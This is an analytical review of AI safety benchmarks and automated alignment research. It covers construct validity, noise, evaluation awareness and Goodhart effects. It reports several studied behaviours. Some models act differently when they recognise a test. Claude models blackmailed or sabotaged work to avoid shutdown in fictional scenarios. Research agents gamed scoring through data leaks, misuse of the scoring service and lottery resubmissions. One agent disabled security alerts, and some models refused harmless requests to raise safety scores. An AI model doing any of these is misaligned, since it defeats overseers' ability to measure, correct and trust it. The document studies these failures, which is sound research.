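### Probability times severity

Safety engineers usually estimate a risk by multiplying the probability of a harmful event by its severity. A pass rate gives neither; it measures how often a model succeeds on questions the designers picked, which real users may ask often or almost never. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that are harmful.

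They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The refusal rates came from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Two of their four published results don't follow from the formula, so the last column below gives recalculated values for all four.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unsafe answers per million queries |
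|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The model does worst on violence and extremism if judged by refusal rate alone. But users ask for sexual content much more often. After correcting for this, sexual content produces about six times as many unsafe answers as violence and extremism, which reverses the published order of the two categories. The recalculated numbers are still rough, since they assume that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

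The table still leaves out severity. Suppose an unsafe answer about violence did ten times as much harm as one with sexual content. Violence would then total 15,300, against 9,010 for sexual content, and would be the larger risk again. A developer who reports only a pass rate is still making a judgement about severity, because averaging the failures treats them all as equally bad.

Where data exist, researchers can estimate the financial loss from the failures a benchmark measures. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized company using GPT-4 Turbo. The model failed 0.6% of the relevant benchmark items, about 1% of queries were of the kind those items test, and about 0.2% of infringements led to a lawsuit. With 3.6 million queries a year, this gives 0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 = 0.43 lawsuits a year. At an average of $31,591 in damages, the expected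 annual cost is about $13,600, which they offer only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

One small benchmark tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated harm was about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation used a much higher figure for the number of teenagers using OpenAI's product. An estimate that depends on the number of users is sensible for a regulator deciding where to look first, but it would make a poor hill-climbing benchmark because a developer could improve its score by losing users.

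Nearly every factor needed to calculate the expected harm from a catastrophe is missing. WildChat can't show how often an AI agent will have a realistic opportunity to take control of something important. Because the severity is so large, the result depends almost entirely on a tiny probability. If eight billion lives are at stake, a probability of one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, and one in a thousand means eight million. A benchmark's 2% failure rate in an invented scenario gives no way to choose between those probabilities.

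### Tests that share a name

Researchers can check whether tests of the same property agree even without knowing the true risk. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which models barely differed and four that gave unreliable rankings because of how models formatted their answers, leaving 48.

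Capability benchmarks in the same group consistently ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between tests in the same group were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model did well, and a competitor could choose another that reversed the result.

The capability tests agreed with each other, but they may not distinguish knowledge from reasoning, because knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as with other knowledge benchmarks. This fits the finding in *Safetywashing* that one number captures most of the variation in capability. No single number seems to capture most of the variation in safety.

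The scoring method had a surprisingly large effect on whether benchmarks agreed. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format (such as multiple choice, or free answers marked by a language model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Similarly, a bias benchmark's results for gender were closer to its own results for race than to another benchmark's results for gender.

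Some tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Even the BBQ questions that can't be answered from the text may partly test reasoning. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. It might answer "John" just because it reasons badly. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender. It is penalised for differences between groups, so a model that knows more about actual inequality may score worse.

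The results held for models released both before and after October 2024. But Desai and colleagues chose the groups themselves, partly because many test designers had described their concepts vaguely. The study included only single-turn tests. It also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may be why the capability tests all agree.

### Strictness, truthfulness and something else

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the underlying properties that could produce such a pattern. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). A model whose ability is one unit above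 a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly when a is 1, and a 95% chance when a is 3.

They treated safe responses as correct answers and collected results from 192 models on eight benchmarks. For the 134 models with complete results, they estimated a separate ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to find a smaller set of factors that could explain the correlations between these abilities. They chose three factors, which explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for one factor and 69% for two.

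The clearest factor was how strictly models refused. Models that refused harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse them on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89). Scores on both had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as that of a model that judged half of each kind of request correctly. An average of several refusal tests would make indiscriminate refusal look safe.

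Truthfulness formed a second factor and was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. A third factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm, combined AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, with a test of health questions. The pairing is odd, but these are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose scoring relies on matching set phrases in the reply, so the factor might reflect the scoring method as much as any kind of harm. Desai and colleagues' results make that explanation plausible.

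Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their names for the factors only summarise the pattern, and that the data don't clearly show whether there are two dimensions or three. Their method still estimated scores on several benchmarks fairly well from about ten questions, chosen based on each model's earlier answers, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. But a shorter HarmBench still mostly measures strictness. None of the eight benchmarks tested for a tendency to deceive overseers or resist shutdown, so none of the three factors represents one.

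### Agents that change places

Tests in which a model can act are closer to the behaviour that worries people about advanced AI. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues audited four of them on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions.

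On R-Judge's main metric, F1, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones at least to some extent. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct and R is the share of unsafe records that the model identifies. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program has P = 0.527 and R = 1, which gives an F1 of 1.054/1.527 = 0.690.

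AgentHarm can favour weak models, because an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first among the 18 models that completed the three main tests. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a correlation that disappeared when they tested more models. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

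Wang and colleagues did find one encouraging correlation, of 0.72, between AgentHarm scores and scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, after controlling for MMLU and GPQA scores. Both tests measure willingness to help with something harmful, so their scores ought to agree. With only 19 models, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. The researchers ran each model once per benchmark and consider all their comparisons exploratory.

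*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour. Thirty-four use a sandbox, an isolated environment with artificial or restricted tools. Twenty-four measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing could score well on them. Two give more weight to more severe failures. Only six directly test an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, and the rest mostly rely on a malicious user, an attacker, other agents or a tempting incentive. None of the 40 has been checked against records of real incidents.

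They also compared 12 recent models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked them similarly. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Grok 4.20 had the worst results on tests of whether models carry out harmful tasks and whether they break rules to meet a target, but the best on AgentDojo, which tests whether they resist hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often but followed the hidden instructions every time.

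The figure of 0.10 is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses only the 11 models with complete results, and ten of them scored zero on InjecAgent, so one of the four rankings contains almost no information. On AgentHarm, the difference between 4% and 6% is one task out of 50. Three of the most capable models failed AgentDojo completely. Li and colleagues argue that these failures are real because the rankings agree across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but a set-up mistake that affected every workplace would also produce consistent results. The large reversals in ranking are harder to dismiss, and they are enough to show that a model's score on one agent-safety benchmark can't substitute for its score on another.

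### Why a noisy test looks independent of capability

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that random scores would meet their standard of a correlation with capability below 40%. This is a practical concern because the rankings in these studies are unstable, and measurement error pulls every correlation toward zero.

Noise in test scores weakens the observed correlation between two measures, an effect psychologists call attenuation. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the models. If the real differences on a safety test have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the variances are 4 and 16, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2.

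Suppose the property has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability, and researchers measure capability perfectly. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.2 = 0.36. This is below the 40% cut-off, so the benchmark seems to measure something that capability doesn't improve. If the designers wrote ten times as many equally good questions, the variance of the noise would fall from 16 to 1.6, and reliability would rise to 4/5.6 = 0.71. The observed correlation would then be about 0.68, and the benchmark would fail the rule only because it had become more reliable.

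The same thing can happen when models barely differ on a safety property. Khoja considers such a benchmark harder to misuse, but when the real differences are small, noise can more easily determine the ranking, so a low correlation is less informative.

Noise doesn't explain every low correlation. Wang and colleagues compared two halves of a test that counts how often models resort to blackmail or leak information, and found a reliability of 0.70. At that level, a true correlation of 0.8 would still appear as about 0.67. Across 21 models, they observed a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour on this test, and correcting for noise would make it more negative, at about −0.53.

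Designers could largely solve the problem by publishing a reliability estimate next to the correlation with capability. They could estimate reliability by splitting the test in half, as Wang and colleagues did, or by running it twice. Repeated runs measure only the randomness in a model's answers, so splitting the test is a better way to find out whether different questions would have given the same ranking. Neither method shows what the test measures, since a very reliable strictness test can still give a model a higher score for refusing harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework.

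### When a model recognises the test

High reliability also doesn't rule out an error that affects every run in the same way. Such an error can arise because models often recognise that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Asking directly probably gives an upper limit on how well models recognise tests in practice, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

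OpenAI has measured how often its models say, without being asked, that they are being tested. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to a test of whether they heed warnings and to similar situations from real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model, and wrongly said so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

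All six models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they infer that they are being checked. Their performance seems to have depended on what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The real cases only approximately matched the test, so some of the gap between test and real use may have other causes.

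Recognising a test can therefore make a model's score too high or too low, and a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, which outsiders would also need to know. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites a study that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested, so the effect probably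 varies between models and situations.

Models' ability to recognise tests makes it harder to find safety scores that don't rise with capability. If newer models are better at noticing tests and behave better when they notice them, their safety scores will rise with capability even if their behaviour in real use stays the same. Ren and colleagues' method would show the correlation but not whether behaviour in real use had improved.

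### If safety is many things

Designers of safety benchmarks can reasonably answer some of these results by saying that safety may not be a single property. Desai and colleagues compare it to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. A baby can have a strong pulse and poor breathing without either measurement being wrong. Similarly, a model might refuse to help a criminal but be easy for an attacker to trick, so two tests that disagree about its safety could both be right.

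Wang and colleagues also expected their benchmarks to disagree, and objected only to using one in place of another. Disagreement is easier to defend between AgentHarm and AgentDojo, whose designers set out to measure different behaviours, than between tests that share a name. If two bias benchmarks rank models differently because bias takes several forms, their designers should be able to say which form each one covers and predict which other tests it will agree with. Without such a prediction, someone could cite any disagreement as evidence that safety is complicated.

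Doctors can check whether adding up the five signs in the Apgar score is reasonable by finding out whether babies with low scores need more help or are more likely to die. AI researchers who average honesty, strictness and resistance to jailbreaks have no similar outcome to check against. The average may still be useful for comparing products, but its weights reflect the designer's opinion.

A system that is truthful, polite and hard to jailbreak but would disable its own monitoring could have a high average safety score and still be unsafe. When one failure could be irreversible, the worst result matters more than the average. This is a reason for benchmarks aimed at existential safety to report separate scores, although the Center for AI Safety advises having one headline number.

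### What a test for catastrophe would have to show

A group that wants to test whether AI agents would resist being shut down needs evidence that its score reflects this tendency and not something easier to produce. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to resist should score badly, and a weak model shouldn't pass just because it tried to resist and failed. Another group's test, with different scenarios and a different scoring method, should rank the models in roughly the same order. Both groups should report how reliable their scores are, so that readers can tell real disagreement between the tests from noise.

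To measure how safe AI agents are, researchers would have to watch them act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do. An agent at work might have to piece the same situation together from emails, chat messages and files, and it could take many actions that no list of answers includes. Inferring safe behaviour from a questionnaire means assuming that a model's answers carry over to its actions once it has tools, and that its behaviour in the tested situations carries over to real ones. The paper treats the first assumption as an open empirical question and its own case against it as preliminary. A valid test would need evidence for both assumptions, including evidence that agents behave the same way when they don't think anyone is testing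 them.

Researchers could check whether a safety benchmark predicts small incidents, though they can't check its predictions of a catastrophe. Infobae describes one such incident, in which an OpenAI agent interpreted a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as covering security alerts, and turned them off. Researchers could publish the benchmark's scores for several new models before release, predict which models would interfere with monitoring most often, and compare the prediction with developers' records of such incidents. A wrong prediction would be a strong reason to distrust the benchmark, though a correct one would not prove that it predicts catastrophes.

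It is hardest to show that a very rare event is rare enough. If an agent misbehaves with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 clean trials the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, agents handling a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. Evaluators would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million.

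Even three million trials would be enough only if they were a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet. They wouldn't be if the agent behaved well until it had a real opportunity to escape control, because its failures would be concentrated in situations that researchers can't safely create. The group would then need other evidence of what the agent would do in those situations, perhaps from its internal workings, and a way to show that this evidence was reliable.

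## What happens when a safety score is optimised hard?

A popular benchmark attracts many attempts, and people build on whichever method scored highest. Picking a method this way makes that method's score misleading, even if the test is fair and nobody cheats.

### How luck gets into the winning score

Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ways of training a model to be honest and scores them all on the same test. A method's true quality is the score it would get with unlimited questions. Across the 100 methods, true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 5. Each score is the method's true quality plus an independent sampling error, which is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07.

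The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning method scores about 50 + 2.51 × 7.07 = 67.7. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead over the mean. Its true quality is about 58.9, and nearly nine points of its score are luck. In general, the average share of the lead due to quality equals the test's reliability, which is 0.5 here. If the reliability were 0.2, four fifths of the lead would be luck.

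This form of Goodhart's law is fairly harmless. The laboratory can retest the winner on new questions, where it will score about 59. Trying more methods still helps, since the best of 10,000 would score about 77 and have a true quality of about 64.

The problem is worse if some methods exploit the test. Suppose one method in 100 teaches the model to dodge questions in a way that the scoring rule counts as honest. The method's true quality is 40, but dodging adds 40 points, so it scores about 80 and usually beats the best ordinary method. A laboratory that tries ten methods has a 10% chance of including at least one that exploits the test. With 100 methods the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. Trying more methods therefore tends to produce a worse winner, and new questions of the same kind won't expose the trick, because the model dodges those too.

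### Agents that do the climbing

AI agents can try 500 methods on one safety test in days, which a research group that designs every experiment by hand may never do. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which agents did much of this work. It calls them automated alignment researchers because they propose, run and revise alignment experiments by themselves.

The first experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels some training data, often wrongly, and the researcher tries to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs as well as if they had all been correct. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of test items right, the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels, and a new method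 brings it to 75%, the method has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 75% of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents were free to invent methods, while the humans were tuning existing ones, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of a large search than of who is the better researcher.

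The agents could also submit to the test as often as they liked, so the 97% probably includes some luck. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and code. The second worked for mathematics but failed for code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but there is no evidence yet that the gain carries over to a production model.

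The agents also gamed the scoring. Some found accidental patterns in the data that revealed answers, and others used the scoring service in ways its designers hadn't intended. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new tricks. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely low, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

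The second experiment applied the same idea to safety benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read earlier results, write up a method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. It never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

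Each problem had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. This discourages agents from doing very well on one benchmark while neglecting the others.

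According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On deception they closed 85%, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents' figure is the average over several runs of the best of more than 150 attempts in each run. The human figure is the average for proposals by six researchers, from a group of 28 who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and up to eight hours to devise each method. The agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

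The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The agents still beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware for training, while the researchers were paid $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

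Luck explains only part of these gains. The benchmarks had about 200 questions on average, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 methods were equally good, the best would beat the average by chance by about 9 points on one benchmark, or about 5 points when scores are averaged over three. With 50 points left to gain, 5 points is about 10% of the gap. That is small compared with the 85% for deception, but not with the 26% for sycophancy, the hardest of the ten problems.

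A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none became the method that the team reported.

Chen and colleagues also ran into the worse form of Goodhart's law. In a separate experiment, agents spent a week improving the safety of a larger, 32-billion-parameter model across ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version got 48 points on a combined safety score, more than twice the 21.6 of the best version the team accepted, but many of those points came from refusing harmless requests. The team had expected this and had already set a limit on needless refusals, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected versions. Without that limit,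 the search would have selected a model that looked much safer mainly because it refused more harmless requests.

Such limits catch a side effect only if someone has thought to measure it and it is large enough to detect. In the main experiment, a method failed if it clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. But the instruction-following test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on it fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

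### Training on something close to the test

The agents' methods also did better than no training on tests the agents had never seen. For all ten problems, the top method improved the model's score on a withheld benchmark. The method chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It reduced bad behaviour in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI system to invent scenarios and talk to the model to provoke a particular fault.

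Anthropic's earlier attempt to fix a safety problem by hand went less smoothly. Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios, often to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with more of this data.

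Training on scenarios like those in the test nearly eliminated misconduct on that test, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

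A quite different dataset worked better. In it, the user rather than the model faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice. Training on this dataset reduced misconduct on the original test by as much with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on an older version of the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods carry over so well, and they tested them mostly on small and medium-sized models.

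When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains barely carried over to other benchmarks, which helps reconcile the two studies. On a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, the agents' winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other tests of the same problem, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Agents that worked on a single jailbreak benchmark raised its score considerably, but their methods had almost no average effect on three other benchmarks.

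Several different tests therefore seem to give much better protection than one, and training on near-copies of a single test gives very little. The two studies also set different standards for success. Chen and colleagues deliberately withheld tests that involved the same mechanism as the tests the agents had worked on. For deception, both sets of tests covered models that lie under pressure, not models that lie because someone tells them to. The audits in *Teaching Claude Why* covered misconduct much more broadly, so a method could pass the withheld tests and fail the audits.

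### What a withheld test can catch

A withheld test is very good at exposing luck, because a lucky winner's score on it drops to roughly what the method's true quality would earn. It can also expose a method that has copied the style of a particular benchmark.

This protection weakens if people keep using the withheld test to make choices. A laboratory that picks the best of five finalists by their withheld score starts selecting for luck again. Chen and colleagues used the withheld benchmarks to choose which leading method to study further, so they used the Petri audits as the final check because those had no part in the choice.

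A withheld test can also share a flaw with the original. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers checked whether methods worked beyond familiar data by including some test items that were harder than the training items or came from other sources. Some of the agents' shortcuts for mathematics and code worked on those items too. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such methods on entirely new datasets. Even new datasets may not be enough if the model can recognise tests in general and behaves better when it does.

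The Petri results suggest that optimising past the middle of the ranking adds little safety. For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the agents' further optimisation beyond the middle method produced no measurable improvement in the audit. On hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The pattern is tentative because the audit covered only four methods for each problem. The benchmarks may have been unable to guide further improvement, or the small models may have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them.

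An audit also stops being an independent check once agents are optimising for it. In another experiment, the smaller model Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap using about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released had closed 72%. This is impressive for so little data, but the agent was directly optimising the Petri score, so the 65% measures its success on that target. Nobody has shown that the two versions would be similarly close on a test the agent had not worked on.

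### Convincing assessments that are wrong

If agents produce most of the evidence about safety, people will eventually use that evidence to decide whether to release the next model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that relying on agents in this way could lead developers to confidently release a dangerously misaligned system, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything.

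The argument concerns a hypothetical series of models in which each one helps to study its successor. At every step, the developer needs an overall assessment of how likely the successor is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. Some of the work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. Other tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement of them errs in a consistent direction. The argument depends on two such tasks.

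Honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models are only proxies for the property people care about, so someone has to judge what their measurements imply about that property. An agent can run such an experiment without mistakes and still draw the wrong conclusion about how a more capable model would behave.

Errors can also arise when combining evidence from several papers. Suppose someone starts by thinking it equally likely that a model is scheming or not, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 and the probability at about 33%. Treating the papers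 as independent would then understate the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct about its own experiment.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is about. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce far more papers than anyone has time to read. More advanced agents might rely on arguments that people can't follow.

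Science has often recovered from collective errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the evidence that an assessment was wrong could be a catastrophe caused by the released system.

Their argument explains how this failure could happen but not how likely it is. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason to begin with problems that have benchmarks, where a fixed test rather than a reviewer's opinion determines whether a method worked. This is a reasonable precaution for single experiments, but it doesn't help with the overall assessment, because somebody still has to decide whether ten improved benchmark scores are good evidence about a system that might be scheming. Studies of construct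 validity give little reason to assume that they are.

Agents could take over that judgement if there were a good way to train them for it. One possibility is to train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, an agent could become excellent at predicting their results and learn little about honesty. Another possibility is to split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current versions of this approach have no good way to combine the smaller judgements when their uncertainties are correlated.

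### Judging research that has no score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how well AI systems judge research when they can't rely on a benchmark. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and includes only ratings that the researchers were strongly confident in. A model has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

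Claude Fable 5, the best model tested in August 2026, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Nearly all the other models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models at general agentic work. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models may have paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered it.

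The estimate for human researchers is 77%, but nobody took the same test. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly drew one score from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion that produced the label, then checked which proposal in the pair scored higher. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might mark more generously. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

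A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had put in much effort. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both results. It might also change the labels, since discussion and filtering for confidence had already raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%, and requiring a two-point difference then raised it further.

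TASTE's labels record which proposals experts preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. If developers trained agents to raise their TASTE scores, the agents would learn to propose research that experts like after a short reading. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this pressure. They suggest testing agents on completed projects that are too recent to be in the agents' training data, so that the outcome is known and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

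### Which problems get AI labour

Benchmarks influence automated researchers much more directly than human researchers, whose own interests and careers make the influence uncertain. The agents in both experiments worked on the problem they were given and used the score to judge whether an attempt had succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose failures that were already widely studied and models with plenty of room to improve on the available tests. They acknowledge that if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

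The costs also favour problems with scores. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs $960, plus the hardware for training. Duan's rough estimate for building a benchmark was $30,000, about thirty times as much. Once a good benchmark exists, each further attempt costs little, but without one a person has to judge every result. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

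Benchmarks already largely decide which problems this kind of labour goes to. That makes the steering strategy more powerful than Hendrycks and Woodside could have expected in 2022, because agents don't need a publication or any interest in the subject to work on a problem. It also makes a badly chosen test more wasteful, since hundreds of attempts can go into raising a meaningless number before anyone notices. Agents could also help write the tests, but a subtle flaw in a test they wrote would affect all the research that relied on it.

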